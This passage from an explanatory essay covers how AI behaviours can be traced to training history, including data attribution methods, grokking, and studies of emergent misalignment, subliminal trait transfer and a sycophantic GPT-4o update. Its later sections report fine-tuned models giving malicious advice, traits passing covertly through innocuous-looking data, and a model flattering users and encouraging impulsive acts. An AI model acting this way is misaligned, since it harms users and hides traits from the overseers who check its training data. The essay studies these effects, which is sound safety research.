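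W. B. Gallie's work from 1955 suggests that the log lacks what makes a series of events a story, which is either something that persists through them or a direction in which they develop. Ereshefsky and Turner (2019), in *Historicity and explanation*, quote his remark that following a story means more than accepting "one damned thing after another". They invent a story with neither feature. Ada runs to catch a train, her shopping bag reminds another passenger, Benson, that he needs groceries, and Cecilia sees Benson take some apples and buys some too. Each event helps cause the next, but the story poorly explains why Cecilia bought apples. By contrast, the history of the Hawaiian Islands follows one chain of volcanoes as the Pacific plate drifts over a hot spot, which explains why the islands lie in a line. The features that Ge and colleagues tracked can play the same role as the islands,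 because each remains identifiable as it forms, turns and fades.

Such a direction is usually clear only in retrospect. Ereshefsky and Turner point out that nobody can tell whether an isolated population is the beginning of a new species until they see what becomes of it. Similarly, researchers who find a new feature at training step 1,000 can't yet know whether it will matter for grammar.

The philosopher John Beatty argues that narratives are especially good at explaining outcomes that depended on earlier events which could have gone differently. He discusses the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's thought experiment of replaying the tape of life to see whether evolution would take the same course. Training, unlike evolution, can be rerun with another seed. In the PolyPythias runs, the main phases of learning came at about the same time with every seed, while many individual answers differed.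 An explanation of the phases can therefore leave out the seed, but an explanation of one of those answers may have to include it.

### Knowing the recipe without knowing the result

Beatty also asks why anyone would narrate events in a deterministic world to a reader who can infer them from the laws and initial conditions. Ereshefsky and Turner reply that people need narratives because of what they don't know, whether or not the world is deterministic.

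A training run with a complete recipe is a small deterministic world, and knowing its laws and initial conditions is not enough to know how it turns out. The recipe for Olmo 3 32B determines the model's response to every prompt. But unless there is a shortcut, a reader who has only the recipe and the data must carry out about 10²⁴ operations to find out any of those responses. At one operation per second, that would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ years. A reader can learn some of the results from a narrative without doing the computation, but only if someone else has already done the training run.

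Every answer a model gives results from its training recipe, so citing the recipe doesn't explain why the model gave one particular answer. A useful historical explanation has to select something from the training history, and that selection determines what the explanation can account for and how much work it takes to produce.

### Replays, stages and single factors

A full replay repeats every training step, without selecting among them, and produces the exact weights. Researchers can stop it at any step to inspect the network, or change something and see what follows. For Olmo 3 32B, an exact replay takes about 1.1 million GPU-hours and also requires records of the original run. It produces the same weights that researchers could have downloaded, and they must still analyze them. Replays are therefore mainly useful for experiments and for checking a claimed history.

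An account of training stages, like that of Ge and colleagues, is short enough to read. It shows which abilities came first, suggests which ones may depend on others, and may also hold for similar runs. Someone must first train the model and save checkpoints, but readers don't have to repeat the run. Ge and colleagues note that the computation their analysis requires grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints. Such an account omits nearly all the details of training, so nobody could derive the weights from it, and it rarely explains why a model gave a particular answer.

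Many historical explanations name a single factor that made a difference. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, for instance, a larger share of test questions in the training mix made a model more likely to relearn an answer format. This result can be reported in one sentence, however long the training took. But that sentence only explains why the outcome differed between mixtures, not how the extra questions changed the weights.

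To find out whether a factor made a difference, researchers usually have to repeat the training with that factor changed, either from the beginning or from the last checkpoint before the change. If the outcome also depends on the seed, they need several runs of each version. By the usual statistical standards, a handful of runs of each is enough to detect a rise in the success rate from 10 to 90 percent, but detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent takes nearly 400 of each. Data attribution methods try to estimate the effect of training examples with less retraining.

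### The cost of analyzing finished weights

Even if trained networks are deep, it does not follow that fully interpreting one takes about as much computation as training it. The slow growth law limits how quickly a computation can get from a recipe to deep weights, but an analyst already has the weights. Starting from those, even a one-second analysis could produce an explanation almost exactly as deep as the weights, and the law also allows a shallow explanation. The law therefore sets no lower bound on the computation needed for analysis.

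A network with deep weights can be easy to interpret. Suppose a program computes the second million digits of pi and stores them as weights in a network that returns the nth of these digits when given n. These weights may be deep, but an analyst could soon see that the network looks up its answers in a table.

Conversely, weights that take almost no time to produce can be hard to analyze. A neural network can carry out any logical circuit, so a programmer could write its weights directly to make it apply a one-way function to its input and behave differently if the result matches a stored value. An analyst might understand this mechanism and still be unable to find an input that triggers it, because that requires inverting the function.

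The claim also depends on what "fully interpreting" means. Predicting one token of Olmo 3 32B's output takes one pass through the network, about 64 billion operations. Predicting its response to every possible prompt of 100 tokens would take more passes than any computer could ever do. In both cases, the amount of computation doesn't depend on how long training took. If a full interpretation means a short algorithm that people can read, no one knows how much computation it would take to find one, and such an algorithm may not exist.

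In practice, a detailed analysis can take as much computation as training, but for different reasons. The largest crosscoder that Ge and colleagues trained on the smaller Pythia model had about 4.8 billion weights and processed 800 million tokens, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training the model itself on about 300 billion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁰. Crosscoders of this size for all twelve layers would therefore need about as many operations as the original training. If they covered one checkpoint instead of 32, they would need about 3 percent as many. The amount of computation depends on the method and the level of detail, and would be the same if the model had trained for half as long.

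Proving that analyzing a network takes at least a certain amount of computation would require assuming that some problem is hard. One could assume, for example, that the network is cryptic, meaning that finding a near-shortest program for it takes too much computation. Nobody has proved that an ordinary trained network is cryptic, and even a cryptic network might not be hard to analyze. A model whose developers trained it with a secret 128-bit seed is probably cryptic, but an analyst doesn't need the seed to work out how the model matches verbs with their subjects.

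### Origin and present function

Two identical weight files give the same answers even if their histories differ. A correct account of how a structure arose may therefore not reveal what the structure does now, or whether it does anything.

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports 20 experiments in which pairs of networks with different training histories were then trained on the same data. Most pairs came to behave alike, but their internal representations still differed in ways that reflected their histories, and this difference persisted through 50,000 further updates on the shared data. The histories explain the internal difference, but most pairs had hardly any difference in behavior left to explain.

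History can help decide between rival accounts of what a structure does, as Saphra argues in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*. The tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird, lays eggs with markings unique to each female. European scientists first assumed that the markings were camouflage. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton proposed that they help the bird tell its own eggs from those that cuckoo finches lay in its nest. Looking at an egg can't settle the question, but the history of such markings supports Swynnerton. Nesting birds lay eggs with more elaborate markings on continents where parasites like the cuckoo finch have a longer history. When a host species spreads to an island without such parasites, its eggs gradually lose their intricate markings.

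Saphra and her colleagues took the same approach with BERT. Some of its attention heads, the parts that relate words to each other, specialize in linking a verb to its subject or object. Earlier researchers had found that removing these heads did more damage than removing others. Saphra warns that the heads could still be vestigial. The model may no longer rely on them for grammar, but the rest of the network may have become so entangled with them that removing them causes damage.

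Across 25 finished models with different seeds, how closely the specialized heads followed grammatical structure did not correlate significantly with the model's loss or its grammatical ability. This seemed to be evidence against the heads' importance, but the training history suggested otherwise. In three runs with different seeds, the heads emerged abruptly at around step 20,000, the loss dropped sharply at the same time, and grammatical ability jumped soon afterward.

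To test whether the specialization caused the grammatical ability, the researchers changed the training. When they encouraged the specialization, both the heads and the grammatical ability appeared earlier. When they suppressed it, the model's grammar stayed poor throughout training. Suppressing it only briefly at the start improved the model's overall performance.

These results are good evidence that BERT needs the specialized heads to learn grammar. They are weaker evidence that the finished model still uses them, because a model can need a structure to learn something and not use it afterward. Removing the heads from the finished model is a more direct test, although entanglement can distort the result.

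## Estimating which training data caused a behavior

Removing a component from a trained network tests whether the network uses it. Data attribution applies the same idea to the training data, estimating how an output would have changed if the developers had left out certain examples. This output, called the query, can be the loss on a test picture or the probability of a particular answer. The direct method, leave-one-out retraining, trains a new model without the example and compares its output with the original model's. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this usually takes far too much computing.

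CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Timings in *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) imply that one training run of ResNet-9, a small image classifier, takes three to five minutes on one A100 GPU. At four minutes per run, retraining without each image in turn would take about 3,300 GPU-hours, or more than four months on a single GPU. Retraining Olmo 3 32B once takes 1.1 million GPU-hours, so testing 100 suspicious documents one at a time would take 110 million. One retrained model is enough to measure how the removed examples affected any number of outputs, but each new removal requires another run.

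### The linear datamodeling score

Attribution methods try to predict the results of such retraining without doing it. To compare them, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS). An attribution method gives every training example a score for the query. Adding up the scores of the examples in a subset gives a prediction for a model trained on that subset alone. The researchers draw many random subsets, train a model on each, and check whether the predictions put the models in the right order:

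LDS = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (m(m² − 1))

Here m is the number of subsets, and d is the difference between a subset's predicted rank and its actual rank. If a method ranks four subsets 1, 2, 3, 4 and their actual ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4, the sum of d² is 2 and the LDS is 0.8. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random ranking gives 0 on average.

The test itself takes a lot of compute. Park and colleagues trained 500 models, five on each of 100 subsets containing half of the training data. Later studies often remove only 1 or 5 percent of the data, so their scores are not directly comparable. Because the LDS depends only on order, a method can score high and still be wrong about the size of every effect.

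### Influence functions

An influence function uses only the finished weights and repeats none of the training. It estimates how far the best weights would move if one example no longer counted. For N training examples, removing example m moves the weights by about

Δθ ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(m)

∇L(m) is the gradient of the loss on example m. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Where the loss curves more steeply, a gradient of the same size changes the weights less. Multiplying Δθ, the change in the weights, by the gradient of the query gives the effect on the query.

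Suppose a model with one weight w has to match 100 numbers, with loss (w − x)²/2 for each number x. The best w is their average, say 5, and H is 1. If one of the numbers is 15, its gradient is 5 − 15 = −10, so the formula predicts that leaving it out changes w by −0.1. The average of the other 99 numbers is 485/99, or about 4.899, so the true change is about −0.101.

A network with ten million weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁴ entries, so researchers approximate it, commonly with EK-FAC, which uses much smaller matrices for each layer. The method also needs a gradient for every training example. Computing these gradients takes about as much work as one pass through the data, but estimating the curvature often takes longer.

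The derivation assumes that there is one best set of weights and that training reaches it. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is unrealistic for deep networks, because they have many solutions and training usually stops before reaching any of them exactly. The formula also ignores the optimizer and when each example appeared during training. If a model trains on one dataset and then on another, the formula treats the final weights as the best for both, even if the model has forgotten much of the first.

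Influence functions are nearly exact in simple problems where the loss is convex. Ilyas and Engstrom tested EK-FAC and TRAK, another approximate method, on ResNet-9 by removing random sets of 1 percent of the training images. The predictions correlated only weakly with the results of retraining, with a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of about 0.25.

### Tracing gradients along checkpoints

TracIn, a method from 2020, uses checkpoints saved during training. A gradient step on example m changes the loss on query q by about −η ∇L(q)·∇L(m), so it helps if the two gradients point in similar directions. TracIn adds up these products over the checkpoints:

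score = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(q; θₜ) · ∇L(m; θₜ)

TracIn needs the gradients of the training examples at each checkpoint, so using six checkpoints takes about six passes through the data. It doesn't account for how later training alters the change an example made to the weights. In the earlier example with loss hw²/2, each later step multiplies any change to the weight by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, half a percent of the change is left after 50 steps if h = 1, and 95 percent is left if h = 0.01, but TracIn counts the full change in both cases.

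Using more checkpoints doesn't correct this. Park and colleagues found that it hardly improved TracIn's accuracy. However, when Bae and colleagues stopped training after only three passes through partly corrupted data, TracIn did better than influence functions, which assume that training has finished.

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested the simplest version, which uses gradients from one checkpoint, on small language models trained from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic. The query was the loss on held-out arithmetic problems. The method's LDS was between −0.08 and 0.21, so its scores had almost no relation to the results of retraining, even though they looked plausible in rating the arithmetic as helpful and the web text as harmful.

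### Following a change through the rest of training

Unrolled differentiation includes the effect of later training steps. If training on an example at step k changes the weights by a small amount, each later step t multiplies that change by the matrix I − ηₜHₜ, where I is the identity matrix, ηₜ is the learning rate, and Hₜ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. Applying these matrices in order gives the resulting change in the final weights.

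The calculation needs the weights at every step. Bae and colleagues reported in 2024 that the largest network anyone had unrolled exactly had 300,000 weights. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average curvature and gradients within each as constant. In a direction with curvature h, a segment of K steps then multiplies a change by about e^(−ηKh), which can be calculated without going through each step. With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much computing as influence functions with EK-FAC. When all the methods used checkpoints from a single training run, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task.

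MAGIC computes the exact derivative. It gives each training example an adjustable weight, which multiplies that example's loss and is normally 1. Setting the weight to 0 removes the example. The method then works backward through training:

1. Compute how the query depends on the final state, which includes the network's weights and the optimizer's running averages.
2. Load the state and the batch from the last step, and compute how the weight of each example in the batch affected the query through that step.
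3. Work out how the query depends on the state before that step, and repeat for the step before it.
4. Add up the contributions of each example over all steps.

MAGIC can store some of the states and recompute the others from earlier ones. The number of stored states grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so about 20 would be enough for the 656,000 steps of Olmo 3 32B. The whole calculation takes three to five times as long as the original training. If it worked at that scale, one query about Olmo 3 32B would take 3.4 to 5.6 million GPU-hours, but it would score every document in the corpus.

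With 1 percent of the data removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on ResNet-9 and 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a language model from Google, where it covered only fine-tuning. It also predicted the size of the changes almost exactly, while the predictions of EK-FAC and TRAK were off by more than a factor of ten.

The method works only if training responds smoothly to changes in the data, which many standard training procedures do not do. Ilyas and Engstrom often fix this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point. The scores then leave out the influence of data from those first steps.

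MAGIC has to go through the training run again for each query. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation by measuring well-chosen mixtures of queries and reconstructing each query's scores from them. They pair each backward pass with an extra forward pass. Their results for 500 queries, with 1 percent of the data removed, were as follows.

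| Backward passes through training | LDS, image classifier | LDS, fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

### Datamodels and TRAK

Datamodels rely only on retraining. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and record each model's output on the query. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the output from which examples were included, and each example's coefficient is its score. *Datamodels* (2022) tested such predictions on new subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that they almost perfectly matched the average output of 100 models trained on each subset.

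In their comparison, Park and colleagues used datamodels fitted to as many as 300,000 training runs. The same runs can be reused for every query, but even a hundred would be infeasible for a large language model.

TRAK needs far fewer training runs, often between ten and a hundred. It trains each model on a random subset of the data and replaces the network with a linear approximation around its final weights. It then shrinks the gradients to a few thousand numbers by random projection, applies a standard leave-one-out formula for linear classifiers, and averages the results across models. Park and colleagues report that TRAK matched the accuracy of datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computing on average. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), the linear approximation causes substantial errors but still separates very influential examples from unimportant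 ones. The projection can add large errors if it keeps too few numbers.

### Whether accuracy requires repeating the training

If there is no shortcut to producing a trained network, accurate attribution might require repeating much of the training. The results for ResNet-9 seem to fit this. For one query, EK-FAC and TRAK took 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC and were much less accurate. MAGIC's advantage came from following the particular training run, not from using more computing. MAGIC is a large shortcut compared with 50,000 separate retrainings, but it takes more work than replaying the run once.

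TRAK's results against datamodels suggest the opposite, since TRAK matched them with a small fraction of the training runs. Following more of a run can also make the predictions worse. When Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to the full training of a model with 86 million weights, the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent with each step backward. Over 30,518 steps, even the lower rate multiplies it by about 10⁵³, and the usual 32-bit format only holds numbers up to about 3 × 10³⁸. Nearly 45 percent of the scores were infinite or undefined. Limiting the derivative's size made all the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.17 and 0.22 for two seeds, which could easily be chance.

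The method worked on short stretches of training. On a model with 152 million weights, Lee and colleagues applied it to 100 extra steps from each of four checkpoints and got an LDS between 0.86 and 0.99. With the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 when they extended a stretch to 400 steps, although the batch size had also changed. These short calculations take little compute, but they cover only the data in those steps, so we can't use them to find which documents from early in training led to a skill at the end.

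The growth rate is also a rough estimate of the exponent λ, which determines whether many training steps can run in parallel. At this rate, a small disturbance doubles about every 150 steps, so for this run λ was probably positive and the parallel method would not have helped. Real disturbances stop growing like this once they are no longer small. Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth in the distance between their copies. The derivative describes only tiny changes, which is probably why the scores for the full run failed even after the overflow was gone.

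None of this measures the depth of the weights. An attribution score is a single number, so it is never deep. A formula that takes little compute could therefore predict the effect of removing a document even if there were no shortcut for computing the weights. Such a formula would be evidence against the claim that explaining a behavior requires repeating the training, but not against the claim that the weights are deep.

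### One model or the average over seeds

Leaving out the same documents can have different effects in runs with different seeds. An attribution method can either predict the effect on one particular model or the average effect over all seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom show why the average is a poor guide to one model. Let f be the output of a model trained with a random seed, and f̂ the prediction:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

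The second term is the variation between seeds, and no method that uses only the data can reduce it. MAGIC fixes the seed and the order of the data, so the data fully determine the output and this term is zero.

Suppose that the loss on a query has a standard deviation of 0.3 across seeds, and that leaving out ten documents raises the average loss by 0.02. It would take about 1,800 runs with the documents and 1,800 without them for the difference to reach twice its standard error. If all randomness is fixed, retraining once without the documents gives the exact effect of leaving them out for that model.

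But that effect may not hold for any other model. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, and the rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Someone investigating a released model needs the scores for that model, because an average over many seeds doesn't give the effect on any one model. A developer deciding what to leave out of the next model needs the average, which they can get by averaging accurate scores for models trained with different seeds.

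Training documents can strongly affect a model's behavior without changing the average over training runs. Suppose every run scores 50 percent on a test, but when certain documents are removed, half the runs score 0 and half score 100. The average is the same, although the documents clearly affected the scores. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore predict how the whole distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the data. They identify examples that change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its mean.

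They also show that influence functions emerge as a limit of unrolled differentiation in this setting, without assuming that the loss is convex. This better justifies influence functions for deep networks, as descriptions of many possible runs, and helps explain why they predict a single run so poorly.

### Attribution in large language models

The methods that scale to the largest language models avoid retraining. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions with EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion weights. Nobody can check the scores properly at that size. Computing the LDS for Olmo 3 32B with just 100 retrained models would take 112 million GPU-hours, about 13 times what the Allen Institute used for the entire Olmo 3 family. Researchers have to judge the scores by tests on much smaller models, where influence functions often do badly.

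*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) estimates influence without computing the Hessian. The method makes many small random changes to the trained weights, keeping them close to the original and the training loss low. A training example gets a large score if its loss and the query's loss rise and fall together across these changes. When the loss is nearly quadratic, the scores agree with the classical formula, but the method doesn't require a single best solution. The paper describes it as the first method of this kind to scale to large language models.

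An example's influence can also change during training. Pictures of robins might at first help a classifier learn that sparrows are birds, and later make it harder to tell the two apart. Stagewise attribution therefore scores the data separately for different periods. Lee and colleagues did this with four kinds of arithmetic data:

- Worked examples went through a calculation step by step, in the same format as the test problems.
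- Primitive facts were unconnected sums and products, such as 88 × 2 = 176.
- Verbal procedures described each calculation in words.
- Code traces wrote it as a short program.

Among the 5 percent most influential blocks, worked examples were most overrepresented before the model could solve any test problem, and primitive facts were most overrepresented while the skill was emerging. This broad pattern held across runs with different seeds, unlike the rankings of single blocks.

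### Finding matching text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from the Allen Institute that searches trillions of tokens of training text for passages that match what a model has written. The search uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary, and takes about 42 comparisons for a corpus of 5.5 trillion tokens. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes, the tool first finds, for each word of the output, the longest passage starting there that also occurs in the training data. It then trims passages that break off in the middle of a word and drops those that lie within longer matches. Finally, it ranks the documents that contain the remaining passages.

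Searching the training data for phrases from the model's answer takes almost no computing compared with training. But the search never uses the model's weights, so it would return the same documents if a person had written the answer. A matching document may have had no effect on the answer, for example if the same sentence occurs in thousands of others. The search can also miss documents that did affect the answer, because they may share no phrase with it.

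Small changes in wording can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name splits a long match into short fragments that occur in many documents. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a changed name, but on snippets of more than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did. A match is a good place to start investigating, but only retraining, or an accurate prediction of its result, can show that the document affected the model's behavior.

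### Effects that do not add up

Nearly all attribution methods add up the scores of single examples to predict the effect of removing a group. This fails when examples can replace each other. If a fact appears in two documents and either is enough to learn it, removing one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. The method then predicts that removing both has no effect, when in fact it erases the fact. MAGIC has the same problem because it extrapolates from tiny changes. In the image experiments of Chen and colleagues, its LDS fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when they removed 5 percent of the data instead of 1 percent.

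Lee and colleagues found an extreme case in which worked examples were more than twice as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks as in the data overall. The average score of the worked examples was close to zero. They then resumed training from the point where the skill first appeared, each time deleting either one kind of arithmetic data or the same number of random blocks.

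| Deleted data | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Verbal procedures | 144 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Primitive facts | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

The model could already solve 17 of the problems at the starting point, and without worked examples it lost even that ability. How often the worked examples appeared among the most influential blocks had been a sign of this, but their near-zero average score had not.

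From the worked examples, the model may have learned to feed the result of one calculation into the next, or it may have learned only the layout of the answers. Neither the scores nor the deletions show which. When Lee and colleagues gave their arithmetic models other problems in seven formats, the models solved up to 99 percent in some formats but at most 2 percent when the same problems were written in ordinary English.

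## Behaviors traced to their origin in training

Researchers understand how a network learns addition modulo 113 much better than they understand how Lee and colleagues' models learned arithmetic. They know how the finished modular-addition network computes its answers and how that method formed during training.

### Grokking on modular addition

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Researchers call this late generalization "grokking".

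The finished network adds by rotation. It places each number a on several circles, at the angle wₖa on circle k, and uses trigonometric identities to combine the angles of a and b into the angle of a + b. It then scores every possible answer c by roughly

score(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), with wₖ = 2πk/113

The sum runs over five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and the αₖ are constants. All five cosines equal 1 at the right answer. With a single frequency, two wrong answers would have a cosine of 0.998. These wrong answers differ from one frequency to the next, so only the right answer scores high on all five. Removing the five frequencies from the scores reduced the network to guessing, while removing everything else lowered its loss by 70 percent.

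Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they looked for them at earlier stages of training. They measured how well the network did with only these frequencies (the restricted loss) and how well it did on the training sums without them (the excluded loss).

For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized the training sums and did not use the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it was switching from memorized answers to rotation. The excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test accuracy jumped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorized solution disappeared.

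Nanda and colleagues attribute the switch to weight decay, a common addition to the update rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step. Rotation solves the task with smaller weights than memorization does, so weight decay favors it. Repeated runs support this. Grokking took much longer with less weight decay and never happened without any regularization. With enough training data, the network no longer spent a long period doing well only on the training sums.

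The final weights show the rotation method, but not that the network memorized first or that this method was in place well before accuracy rose. Researchers had to analyze the final weights before they could trace that history, because the analysis told them which frequencies to measure at epoch 2,000. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers usually derive such progress measures from the completed mechanism.

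Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. The task alone also doesn't determine which algorithm a network learns. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work in which transformers learned one of two algorithms for modular addition, called Clock and Pizza, and notes that the training dynamics behind them are much less well understood than the algorithms.

Varma and colleagues (2023) derived two new predictions from the idea that a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit compete under weight decay. A network that had grokked should lose its ability to generalize if training continued on a much smaller dataset (ungrokking), and some dataset sizes should produce late but only partial generalization (semi-grokking). Experiments confirmed both predictions.

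DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured how the description length of such networks changes during training. They simplified the weights as far as they could without changing the training loss by more than a fixed tolerance, then compressed the result with gzip. The compressed size rose during memorization and fell during generalization. It stayed high in networks trained without regularization, which never generalized. Compressing the original weights without simplifying them gave files more than ten times as large, and their size hardly changed during training because they were mostly noise.

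A one-line program can add modulo 113, so this behavior is logically shallow even though the network needed thousands of epochs to learn it. That program doesn't produce the network's exact weights, which could still be logically deep.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Afterward, the model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. When narrow fine-tuning causes harmful behavior in unrelated areas, the effect is called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident.

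In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI with better controls. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Copies of GPT-4o fine-tuned on the incorrect answers became broadly misaligned, while copies fine-tuned on the correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

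Both sets of answers were to the same questions, so the difference must come from the answers. The effect doesn't depend on safety training breaking down, because a version of GPT-4o that never had safety training showed it too. Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers also caused the effect, though a reward carries much less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues therefore suspected that the model already had some representation of general bad behavior, which training only needed to strengthen.

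To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the models before and after fine-tuning. They narrowed the features down to ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on pretraining text in which morally questionable characters speak. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

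Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones because they make those answers more likely. These characters also behave badly in other situations. Some reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning after training.

The fine-tuning part of this explanation rests on controlled reruns, but the pretraining part has weaker support. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the likely sources of such features in four open-weight models and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This is an attribution result, and a direct test would require pretraining a model without these stories. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona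 Subspace* (2026) adds that the relevant directions can be identified in a model before it becomes misaligned, so fine-tuning does not have to create them.

Measurements inside a model can also give early warning of misalignment. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health answers or 75 percent of the code samples were bad. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5 percent, when the usual test found no misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on them afterward.

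It remains uncertain how strong and lasting the effect is. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated it with 35 more training steps on secure code, using four examples per step. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similarly quick recovery in its experiments depended mostly on differences in answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again.

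Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that measured rates of misalignment also depend on the test questions, the judge and the cutoff for a bad answer. In their tests of eight models and 13 datasets, models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in different ways. Wang and colleagues also saw such differences, and no single feature reproduced the pattern of any fine-tuned model.

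### Subliminal learning

Someone who read the fine-tuning data in those experiments could at least have noticed the bad answers. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the data contain no visible sign of the trait the model acquires.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed the original procedure closely:

1. Instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and have it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
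2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal.
4. Ask the student about its favorite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when both models derive from the same original model. It also cites recent work in which a trait passed between different models, though the training questions in that work covered a broad range of subjects.

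One proposed explanation is that a model's outputs are entangled, so raising the probability of one number also raises the probability of an unrelated word such as "cat". If these links differ between models, a student with different weights wouldn't pick up the same trait from the same numbers. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that the effect depends on the tokens that teacher and student predict differently. When they left those tokens out of the training loss, the effect disappeared.

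Nief and colleagues show that the training method matters as well. Their students learned through LoRA, which keeps the original weights W₀ fixed and trains only a small addition:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, so a low rank r allows only simple changes to the weights. The constant α sets the size of the change. When the teacher's favorite animal was the wolf, wolves appeared in 1 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers at rank 2, 50 percent at rank 32 and 10 percent at rank 512, compared with 9 percent without fine-tuning. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

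It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. At rank 32, the share fell from 50 to 13 percent when the researchers left out the default prompt they had used in training. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact. But the original study also found subliminal learning in models that OpenAI fine-tunes for customers. OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method, so Nief and colleagues' explanation may not cover those models.

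In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. This made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model, which suggests that the numbers carry information about the weights rather than a hidden message about animals. They also found that the gradients of the training data correlate with the direction they had used to give the teacher its trait. Inspecting the data together with the model might therefore reveal a trait that can't be found by reading the data alone.

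Replaying the student's training would reproduce its preference for wolves exactly, but it wouldn't show where the preference came from. This is because the training uses only the student's starting weights and a list of numbers, and the instruction to love wolves appears only in the record of how those numbers were produced.

### OpenAI on flattery and goblins

Developers of commercial models know more about their training than outsiders do, but they don't always test their explanations by retraining.

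On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Three days later, OpenAI began restoring the earlier version.

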